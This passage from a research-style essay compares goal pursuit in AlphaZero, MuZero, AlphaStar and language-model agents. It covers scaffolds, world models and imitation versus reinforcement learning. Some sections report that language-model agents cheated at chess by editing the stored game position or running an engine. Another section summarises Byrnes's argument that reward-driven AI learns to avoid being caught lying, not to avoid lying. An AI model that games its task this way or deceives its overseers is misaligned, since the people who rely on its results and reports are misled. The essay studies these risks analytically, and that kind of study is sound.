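Those results concern models that reasoned only when prompted. Developers now train models to reason. OpenAI writes that its models learn to produce private reasoning before each reply or tool call, and that its products keep this reasoning in the conversation and summarise it when it grows too long. The scaffold's main contribution has shifted towards providing memory and tools and dividing up the work.

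*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a long-running agent of this kind, which had nine hours on a single graphics processor. The agent tests a hypothesis about a game's rules with a short batch of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available after the earlier context has gone. Nobody trained the network on the test games, so whatever the agent learned about a game was in its context or its files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. In one submission, the system switched six hours into the run to a different set of weights, trained further by reinforcement learning. The agent's instructions and notes survive such a switch because they are separate from the weights, whereas an AlphaZero that lost its weights would lose its learned goal and nearly all its skill.

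For ARC-AGI-2, an older test made up of static puzzles, Frieder used a team of agents. Several wrote and tested candidate programs in separate workspaces, and another, the refiner, inspected their solutions and revised the answers. Each agent in such a team can have its own instructed goal. The refiner's is to improve other agents' answers, and it may need to know little about the team's overall purpose. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, list reasoning, acting and this kind of interaction as the three defining abilities of language-model agents.

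### The same model in different scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest experiments in which the scaffold changes and the model stays the same. The score is based on the number of actions an agent uses on each level, relative to the number people needed on their first attempt. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as people did. A low score can therefore mean that the agent failed levels or that it completed them using many more actions than people did.

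In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on these games. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. If each cell of the grid takes one character, a frame takes 4,096, so the context had room for about 42 frames.

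OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older part of the conversation instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The model also spent less time reasoning before each action, since it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch every turn.

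OpenAI sells the interface that made the difference, but ARC Prize's own tests of later models found gaps at least as large. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) compared a standard scaffold, which let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, with a "provider adapter", which preserved the model's reasoning and used compaction. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, December 2026) reported the same comparison for two newer models.

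| Model | Standard scaffold | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort mattered a lot in the standard scaffold but hardly at all in the other, plausibly because much of the extra reasoning went into reconstructing what the standard scaffold had discarded. The choice of scaffold also affects which model looks best. Faisal ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first in the standard scaffold, at 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

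A more specialised scaffold can raise scores further. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's mechanism as an executable program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95.35% on the public games. This score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, but these reruns are unlikely to explain most of the difference from 38.3%.

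People disagree about how much credit the model deserves for such a score and how much belongs to the scaffold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every user, but rules out scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. This rule is sensible for comparing models, since a custom scaffold can contain part of the programmer's own solution, but it is less useful for deciding how goal-directed an agent is. AlphaZero's search is also hand-written code, and people count it as part of AlphaZero when they describe what AlphaZero does. Any measure of effort that adjusts for capability therefore has to specify the scaffold as well as the model.

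### How well language-model agents play

Kolasani and colleagues tested over 50 models at chess against a player that chose legal moves at random. Only the strongest reasoning models beat it consistently, even though every model could retrieve the list of legal moves. In 2025, OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, reached a rating of 758 against a chess engine set to various strengths. In 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings above 2000 for newer models, though on a different scale.

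Kaggle Game Arena pits language models against one another. Under the original chess rules, which Chessdom reported in 2025, models received only text input, had no tools and no help checking their moves, and played more than 40 games per pairing. o3 won the opening exhibition, which Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes as a knockout between eight models, separate from the all-play-all ranking. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led that ranking by February 2026, and that the two models mention piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety in their reasoning. This is suggestive, but any model trained on chess books can produce such phrases without using them to choose its move.

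Long video games test whether an agent can keep working towards a goal. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game that takes people many hours, in a scaffold that gave it only images of the screen. It also beat the card game Slay the Spire by operating a computer, and completed a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. The last result is the most informative because the model cannot have read a walkthrough. However, OpenAI reports only single successes and does not say how many attempts failed.

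*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) allows a loose comparison with AlphaStar. It gives a language model one hour to write a C++ program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of AlphaStar's game. The model can test its program in practice games and revise it before the final matches. In October 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced programs that won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people, who had far more than an hour. The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it ran against strong opponents. More practice may have caused the better scores, or better models may simply have practised more.

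An earlier version of the test, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), ran every model in the same *ReAct*-style scaffold, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied. In the October version, which used each developer's own scaffold, GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead. The reasoning settings and scoring also changed, so the change of scaffold may not explain the different result.

### Why an agent loses

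A lost game is poor evidence about an agent's goal unless we know why the agent lost. Illegal moves are the easiest cause to identify. *LLM Chess Leaderboard* reports how much of the maximum game length a model completes before it breaks the protocol, and separately reports a win rate that ignores losses caused by breaking it. A model can therefore rank high on strategy and low on following the format, or the reverse. Giving the model a list of legal moves removes one source of error, but the games against the random player showed that it doesn't ensure the model chooses a good one.

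An agent that loses state, by contrast, makes valid moves but repeats experiments, drops plans and rediscovers what it already knew. This can look like weak commitment to the goal. The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence against that reading for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors, because the same models pursued coherent strategies as soon as the scaffold preserved their reasoning. Faisal reports another remedy, from the paper that won first prize in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition. Alexis Fox and co-authors gave the model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code.

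Weak calculation is easier to study separately when the model has no game history to track. Each of Epoch AI's puzzles is a single position with one best move. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the highest model score was below 40%. Among five human players who tried 20 puzzles each, the best two, rated 2400 and 2035, scored 75%. A wrong answer may still have a cause other than weak calculation, because the model receives the position as a line of letters and numbers and may misread where a piece stands before it calculates anything.

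The hardest case is an agent that seems to give up. In the first version of Epoch AI's test, several Claude configurations often used up their token allowance without submitting a move. An outside audit recommended reporting these cases separately from wrong answers. The second version, in October 2026, prompts a model to continue when its output hits a length limit, and such failures became less frequent. A model that a length limit cuts off mid-calculation has not given up, but one that ends its turn without a move and with plenty of budget left may have, and the scaffold's prompt to continue then hides the lapse. This question doesn't arise for a game agent, because its program requires a move every turn.

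Some draws can also make it look as if a model is not trying to win. In a sample game on the leaderboard's page, GPT-4o Mini and the random player reached the 200-move limit with the model ahead 18 to 16 in material. Most models of 2024 could not force a win even against random moves, so the draw more likely reflects a lack of skill than a change of goal.

### Closed and open sets of actions

In chess, AlphaZero can only choose among legal moves. It has exactly 20 in the starting position and more or fewer later, and none of them lets it tamper with the clock, the opponent or the file that stores the result.

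A language-model agent's set of actions depends on its scaffold. With only the three chess actions, it is as confined as AlphaZero, because the parser returns an error message for anything else. With a command line, it can enter any text. About 10¹⁹⁸ strings of 100 ordinary keyboard characters are possible, and although nearly all are useless, some are commands that start a chess engine or edit a file. Writing a StarCraft program falls between these two cases. In the September version of that test, the model had only three tools, for compiling, practising and reading reports of games, but it could submit any program to the compiling tool.

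An open set of actions gives an agent more ways to satisfy the instruction "win this game." An agent with a command line might work out its own moves, run the chess engine Stockfish, or edit the stored position, and any of these could lead the program to display a win. In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues reported that some language-model agents cheated when playing against a strong chess engine. AlphaZero has no action that would break the rules of chess, so the fact that it has never cheated is not evidence that it has any regard for them.

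The designers of a test can deal with this by limiting the available actions or by stating the rules. Epoch AI asked its human volunteers to work alone and without a chess engine, because they had computers and could have used one. The models' prompt contains no such request, but their scaffold limits what they can do by providing a tool for submitting a move and none for running an engine. Outside such tests, people give agents command lines and browsers so that the agents can find methods nobody listed in advance. The person then has to rule out unwanted methods in the instruction, or the model has to infer from its training which methods the person would accept.

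## Exact, learned and implicit models of the environment

An agent that plans needs an environment model to predict what its actions would lead to. AlphaZero has the exact rules of its game as a program, so its search always computes positions correctly, though its network may misjudge how good they are. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules. A language model can predict consequences from what it learned in training, and it can also write the rules as a program and use that program to search.

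### MuZero's three functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules in AlphaZero's search with three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function, h, turns recent observations (board positions or screen images) into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
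- The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero runs h once on the real position and then g once for each move. Its tree search is nearly the same as AlphaZero's, but uses hidden states in place of positions.

MuZero trains on recorded games it has played in the real environment. Each training example starts at one moment in a game. The function h receives the observations up to that moment, and g receives the next five actions MuZero took. At each step, the policy should match the share of search visits each action received, and the predicted reward should match the reward MuZero received. The value should match the final result in a board game or, in Atari, the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. A single loss adds up the errors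 in these predictions, so all three functions learn together.

No term in MuZero's loss compares its hidden state with the board or screen. If scenery in an Atari game never affects the score, the hidden state can leave it out and the predictions will be just as good. The reward therefore shapes both what MuZero learns about its environment and how it acts. AlphaZero, by contrast, is given the rules of the game, which would be the same whether its reward favoured winning or losing.

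### What remains of the rules

| | AlphaZero's search | MuZero's search |
|---|---|---|
| Next position | Rules | Dynamics function |
| Legal moves | Rules, everywhere in the tree | Rules, at the current position only |
| End of the game | Rules stop the search and give the result | Network has to predict the result |

MuZero can search illegal moves deeper in the tree, but its network soon learns to give them a low probability because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past checkmate, where the network should keep predicting the same result.

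MuZero's goal is even harder to change than AlphaZero's. If the rules changed so that delivering checkmate lost the game, AlphaZero's search would avoid any checkmate it found, but MuZero's would keep pursuing checkmate until retraining changed its predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its median score over 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score. The best earlier system, R2D2, which learned without an environment model, had a median of 1,920%. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games.

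In Go, MuZero's learned model matched the performance of AlphaZero's perfect model in searches of up to ten seconds, even though MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate there.

### Errors away from familiar play

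MuZero does not always learn the equivalent of the rules, despite what the Go result might suggest. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested it on three simpler tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. The study compared the total reward that a sequence of actions earned with the model's prediction. The error was close to zero for short sequences but grew with their length, even when the actions came from MuZero's own policy. It was also larger for sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose.

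The second result limits what planning can discover. In the first two tasks, models saved early in training gave badly inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search cannot find a good plan that the model scores poorly.

He et al. then removed the policy's guidance, so that the search favoured no action in advance, and estimated values by random play inside the model. This search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole-balancing task, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. The policy therefore both saves time by pointing to promising moves and keeps the search in regions where the model is accurate. An agent like this can refine what it already does, but is poorly equipped to find a very different way of reaching the same goal.

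### EfficientZero and Dreamer

Later systems trained the model on more than rewards and search results. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which keeps MuZero's design and adds a term to the loss. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the term as (zₜ₊₁ − g(zₜ, aₜ))², where z is the hidden state, a is the action and g is the dynamics function. The term penalizes any difference between the hidden state that g predicts and the one that the representation function computes from the next real screen. The model can therefore learn from every step, including the many on which the score doesn't change. On a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of play, removing the term made results much worse in every game tested.

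The Dreamer systems depend even less on the reward. Dreamer trains its model partly to reconstruct what the agent observes, and then trains a policy on sequences that the model simulates, instead of searching before each action. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested blocking either the reward or the reconstruction signals from shaping the model's representations, and found that Dreamer relied mostly on reconstruction. This version was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a specially designed sequence of lessons. Its successor, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds after learning only from recorded play. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it practised entirely inside its learned model and used a hundredth of the data of an earlier agent that also learned from recordings.

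### Language models as their own simulators

A language model learns about the consequences of actions from text, without a reward for any particular game. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested how much three openly available models knew about the effects of actions in AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and whether stating this knowledge helped them.

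At each of 1,590 decision points, a model rated four candidate actions. At least one was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a container the agent had already left. The model rated the actions alone in one condition, after predicting in writing what each would lead to in another, and after seeing the true outcomes in a third. The table shows how often the model gave its highest rating to an action that a planning program had identified as best. Choosing at random would be right about 26% of the time.

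| What the model saw with each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Its own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The true outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The first row is good evidence of implicit knowledge, since the models did far better than chance without simulating anything. Their own predictions didn't improve their choices, although the results with true outcomes show that they could use accurate information. The most important information was whether an action was possible, and the simulations either got this wrong or repeated what the model's ratings already reflected. Llama-8B described 86% of the impossible actions as succeeding.

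Over whole tasks, however, simulation raised Qwen-27B's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about the same as the true outcomes did (88.8%), although only 32% of the target objects in its simulations were really there. A note listing what the agent had last seen in each place produced two thirds of this gain. Chen and Chen conclude that simulation helps mostly by restating what the agent already believes at the moment it has to choose. Similarly, models did much better on ARC-AGI-3 once the scaffold preserved their earlier reasoning.

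These models were fairly small and looked one step ahead, and Qwen-27B ran with its reasoning mode off. Stronger models may simulate better. But an agent with access to a good simulator may still use it badly, as the title of *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) indicates.

### Rules written as code

A language model can also write a game's rules as a program, which a search algorithm then uses to look ahead. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of a game's rules and records of five plays of the game. The model wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves, computed the next state and detected the end of the game. The researchers tested the program against the records and returned any errors to the model until every test passed or they reached a preset limit. A tree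 search then ran 1,000 simulations with the program to choose each move.

They tried this on ten games, including four they invented so that the model could not have seen them in training. The combination beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of the ten. In the five games without hidden information, it won every match-up and played about as well as the same search using the true rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, so the comparison with the true rules is the more lasting result. In effect, the language model used a page of text and five games to build the kind of environment model AlphaZero has.

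Newer agents, such as Zeng and colleagues', write programs that model the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules they have to infer. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, reports that one such agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5. *Tycho* (2026) reports average scores of at least 98.68 for the newest models under every method it compared, including reasoning without a program. Writing a program still reduces the number of actions that the GPT-6.2 models need. The Claude models don't write one unprompted, but they too need fewer actions when the scaffold automatically triggers repairs to a faulty program.

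World models written as code avoid the gradual build-up of error that affects learned models. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) found that its programs stayed exact where learned-style models drifted, and that planning with a hallucinating model was worse than planning with no model. But a program can omit a rule and still pass its tests. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, added a tie-break rule to a small board game. The rule decided about half of all games between competent players but only 2.5% of random games. A program without the rule could pass every test drawn from random play and get more than 98% of the states in the planner's search right. An agent planning with such a program scored 40.4% against an opponent with the true rules, while two agents with the true rules scored about evenly against each other.

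If a rule decides a fraction q of random games, the chance that it decides none of N games is (1 − q)ᴺ. When q is 2.5%, that chance is 88% for five games and 8% for a hundred. Extra examples did not help the language models, which translated the rules they were given into code but never inferred the missing one. He et al. found a related weakness in MuZero, whose model is also least reliable where it has little data. But MuZero collects new games as it improves, so its data comes to include the situations that good play leads to.

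### Must a general agent have a model?

The designers of the agents described so far either supplied a model of the environment or designed the agent to learn one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned such a model, even if it wasn't designed to.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving between states stay fixed, and the agent can reach any state from any other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable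 chance.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability P, and that the agent has to press it 100 times. It can succeed in either of two ways. If it starts by turning left, the door must open at most r times, and if it starts by turning right, the door must open more than r times. When P is 0.3, the best choice is right for small r and left once r reaches about 30. An observer who varies r and watches only the first turn can find the switching point and work out that P is about 0.3. Doing this for every state and action recovers the whole model, with an error of at most

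√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and an agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal agent would, the error is at most 0.09 at depth 101 and 0.009 at depth 10,001. An agent that only has to reach the right next state needs no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices.

Real agents rarely meet the condition for every goal. In experiments in a randomly generated environment of 20 states, the agents failed some goals completely, but the method still recovered the model with a low average error. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracted a model from an agent that had learned, without any explicit model, to move a jointed arm to just four target positions. The extracted model was accurate enough to train nearly optimal policies for three tasks. Better agents tended to contain better models.

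The theorem does not apply to AlphaZero or MuZero, because each trained agent pursues a single goal. Their environment models are there because their designers included them. The theorem is more relevant to language-model agents, which accept goals of many kinds. It implies that a language model that reliably achieved long sequences of subgoals in a suitable environment would have to contain a world model, although Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, denies that language models have them. Whether any language model is reliable enough is an empirical question. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is competent at only some goals, different models of the environment can fit its behaviour equally well, so the agent may have learned only part of the environment.

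Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, which the agent might never use to plan. Chen and Chen's models, for example, rated actions well without simulating any outcomes.

### Planning outside closed worlds

AlphaZero, at least, can fairly be said to plan only because its world is closed and resettable. Its search cannot run without a program of the rules. In chess, such a program can restore any position, so the search can follow one line, go back and follow another hundreds of times before AlphaZero commits to a move.

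MuZero depends less on a resettable environment, because it searches inside its own model and never needs to take back a real move. Its training still required 20 billion frames of Atari, in games that restarted whenever they ended. Dreamer 4 needed no practice in the real game, though it did need recorded play to learn from. Planning can therefore do without a resettable environment, but an accurate model is much easier to get in one. The experiments on language models also relied on convenient environments. Chen and Chen found the true outcomes by replaying each task up to the decision and trying every action, which a robot in a real kitchen could not do. The ARC-AGI-3 games hide their rules, but they are still small and deterministic.

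When the rules are unknown, an agent has to use some of its actions to discover them, and it may not know which rule it is missing. Hidden states cause a different problem, because a move that wins against one possible hand of cards may lose against another. Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write a second program to guess the hidden part of the game. In gin rummy, this program passed only about half of its tests on new games, and about a tenth when the training records never showed the hidden cards. MuZero's original design does not directly address games with hidden states, such as poker.

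The theorem also guarantees less when some of the state is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that cannot see the full state and that act partly at random. But the extension defines goals in terms of the true state, so an agent could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. If goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent could sometimes be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

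Irreversible actions do most harm when the model is uncertain. Many chess moves are irreversible, such as captures, but AlphaZero can check their consequences exactly before it moves. An agent that deletes the wrong file from a command line cannot try again, and the theorem no longer applies because its proof requires the agent to return to the same state repeatedly. A language model has an advantage over MuZero in this setting because it can have learned from text that deleted files may be unrecoverable, while MuZero would have to experience such losses in training. The language model still has to apply that knowledge to the particular file, and Llama-8B's simulations of impossible actions show that a model can easily predict the outcome its plan requires instead of what will actually happen.

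## Goals learned from human examples and goals learned from reward

Imitation learning raises the probability of what a person did, while reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever led to a high return. Pretraining a language model on text is imitation learning on a very large scale. The two methods produce different policies wherever the usual human choice isn't the best one.

### One chess position, two kinds of training

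Suppose a position occurs often in a database of human games. Most people take a pawn, which exposes their king, and few notice that sacrificing a knight usually wins. For simplicity, we ignore draws and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0.

| Move | Share of people who play it | Chance of winning afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | 70% | 40% |
| Defend | 20% | 55% |
| Sacrifice the knight | 10% | 80% |

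An imitation learner adjusts its policy π to reduce −Σ h(a) log π(a), where h(a) is the share of people who played move a. This loss is smallest when π equals h. With enough data, the learner therefore takes the pawn 70% of the time and wins 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 47% of its games, the same as the people it copied. The loss doesn't include game results, so the learner would learn the same policy even if the sacrifice always lost.

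A reinforcement learner increases its overall chance of winning, Σ π(a) w(a), where π(a) is the probability that it plays move a and w(a) is the chance of winning after that move. Suppose it has an 80% chance of winning after sacrificing a knight and a 40% chance after taking a pawn. Each percentage point of probability shifted from taking the pawn to sacrificing the knight adds 0.004 to the sum. If the learner tries the sacrifice often enough to discover how good it is, it ends up sacrificing the knight every time and wins 80% of its games.

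An imitator can sometimes outplay everyone it learned from, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* with a network trained on chess transcripts. They prove that low-temperature sampling, which favours the most probable moves, can have this effect. Suppose three players each blunder in a third of positions, but never in the same ones. In every position, two of the three then find the right move, so a model that always plays the most common move never blunders. In the position above, however, most people make the same mistake, so always playing the most common move lowers the win rate to 40%.

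The learner could also copy only the people who went on to win. Of these, 60% took the pawn, 23% defended and 17% sacrificed the knight, and a learner that copies them wins about 50% of its games. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes this method as a conservative way of improving a policy. If the learner then repeatedly played new games and copied its own wins, it would choose the sacrifice more than 99% of the time after fifteen rounds. Imitation repeated in this way is a form of reinforcement learning. AlphaZero's policy network also learns by copying, but it copies a search whose values come from the results of games. The important difference is whether game results or human habits determine what the network copies.

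### Inferring an author's aim

The imitation loss doesn't measure outcomes, but people usually act to achieve something, so a model that didn't account for their goals would predict their actions badly. If a chess transcript shows White giving up two pieces to expose Black's king, the most likely next moves are those of a player trying to give checkmate.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models learn to infer an author's beliefs and desires from text. On this account, people form intentions based on their beliefs and desires, then write text to carry out those intentions. A language model sees only the text, but it can continue a document well only if it works out what the author probably believes and wants.

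Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author whose type was not given. The encyclopedia was inconsistent, but 31% of the articles the network generated fitted the first type of author and 33% the second. A simple classifier could identify an article's author type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, the network wrote only that type's statements in 89% of cases.

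Andreas also cites experiments on real text. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing the unit's value. In another experiment, models answered questions that people on the internet often get wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of their answers were truthful. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

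These aims belong to whichever author the context suggests. A pretrained model isn't committed to any of them before it reads the prompt, whereas AlphaZero tries to win every game it plays. Andreas stresses that the experiments found only narrow parts of an author's mental state, in models that still made many errors. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, shows that a model can also infer an aim without acting on it. The study used messages whose senders wanted either recognition or an evaluation. In all six models tested, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to identify which of the two the sender wanted. But three of the models tended to respond to the surface of the message, for example by criticising the code of someone who was sharing a finished project.

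### Asking an imitator for a high score

A user can give an imitating agent its goal as a number. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained the type of network used in language models to imitate recorded play. Before each action, the record gave the total reward the player earned from then on. After training, the user specifies the total they want, and the network predicts the action of a player who would earn it. During play, the program subtracts each new reward from the target.

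Training a network to imitate recorded behaviour, then giving it a high return as a target, can produce better behaviour than any in the data. Chen and colleagues trained a network on random walks through a graph, with a penalty for each step before the goal. Given the highest possible return as its target, the network found the shortest paths. Their method, Decision Transformer, averaged 74.7 on a set of simulated movement tasks where an expert scores 100, compared with 46.4 for plain imitation and 63.9 for a leading reinforcement learning method. Much of the advantage may come from selecting good examples, since imitating only the best recorded episodes worked about as well when data was plentiful.

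In the chess position above, asking for a return of 1 would only reproduce the winners' habits, so the network would still take the pawn 60% of the time. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows the same flaw in a gambling problem where one action guarantees a reward of 1 and another sometimes gives the same reward. A policy conditioned on receiving 1 takes the gamble a third of the time, however much data it has, because some of the successful examples were lucky. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) concludes that the approach is promising mainly when actions have predictable results and the recorded behaviour is good.

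A language model told to "win this game" could have the same problem if it relied on imitation alone. It would do what winners usually do, which may not give it the best chance of winning.

### AlphaStar used both signals

StarCraft II players build an economy and an army and fight in real time, seeing only part of the map. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before receiving the game's result. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that an agent without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies.

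In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues began by training a network for each of the game's three races to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained each network further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The resulting agents had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players.

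AlphaStar was then trained by reinforcement learning, with the same rewards for winning, drawing and losing as in chess. In StarCraft, ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies, because one strategy may beat a second that beats a third that beats the first. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league of current and past agents. The main agents learned to beat the whole league, while exploiter agents looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. After 44 days, the final agents were rated between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8% of ranked players.

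Human play continued to influence AlphaStar during this stage. AlphaStar was penalised whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation-trained network, and in some games it earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. It was therefore trained to win while playing somewhat like a person. The interface let AlphaStar select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, but it seemed not to exploit this ability. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the human data.

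They measured the value of human data in smaller experiments with one map and one race:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, the game's "very easy" computer opponent scored 418, so the agent without human data had barely learned to play. Starting from imitation and then applying reinforcement learning scored only 84 points more than imitation alone, and adding the penalty raised the score by another 380. Human examples seem to have helped most by keeping a wide range of strategies in use while the agent learned which ones won. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has mastered ground units. Its first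 attempts to use air units will make it play worse, so it is likely to abandon them before learning to use them well.

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, so an agent can learn a strong goal of winning without imitating people. Even random play in Go eventually produces a winner, so the reward can guide learning from the first games.

### Byrnes's argument

AlphaStar needed reward to go from good amateur play to top-level play. In his February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a much broader claim about the limits of imitation. He argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will by default lie, cheat and disregard human life whenever doing so serves its goals.

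Random actions virtually never produce a successful company or a new science, so if an AI can do such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, by which he means that the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, as reinforcement learning agents and planning algorithms do. The other is imitation of skilled people.

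Byrnes thinks consequentialist systems are ruthless by default because their algorithms search for whatever actions maximise an objective. In such a system, an objective like "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". He doesn't object to a ruthless chess program, but he thinks a ruthless system that could act in the wider world would be extremely dangerous.

Byrnes thinks that today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining, and that they are not ruthless by default because most of the people they imitate aren't. But he argues that imitation cannot take them far beyond human knowledge, whereas humanity went from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone to copy. He concludes that either language models will never become superintelligent and a consequentialist kind of AI will, or developers will turn language models into consequentialists.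 He expects the former, but believes both lead to ruthless AI unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

To illustrate the limit of imitation, Byrnes imagines millions of language models working in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build new fields of knowledge, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that this process must depend on whether the ideas work, and that its influence would eventually far outweigh what the models had learned from people.

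### Replies to Byrnes

Several commenters doubted that consequentialism and imitation are the only options. One suggested letting a model think for a long time and then training it on its best conclusions. Byrnes replied that some of these conclusions would be wrong, and that the model would become more confident in its errors and build on them. This is a serious problem when nothing outside the model checks the conclusions. AlphaZero avoids it because the rules of the game determine who won.

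Others objected that people pursue goals well enough to build a civilisation and yet are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, but attributes this to social instincts built into the brain's reward system, which nobody knows how to reproduce in AI. One commenter proposed continuing to train a model's character while it learns, so that its existing values shape what it takes from new experience. Byrnes expects that the model would still eventually put measurable success ahead of those values. No experiment has yet run long enough to settle this.

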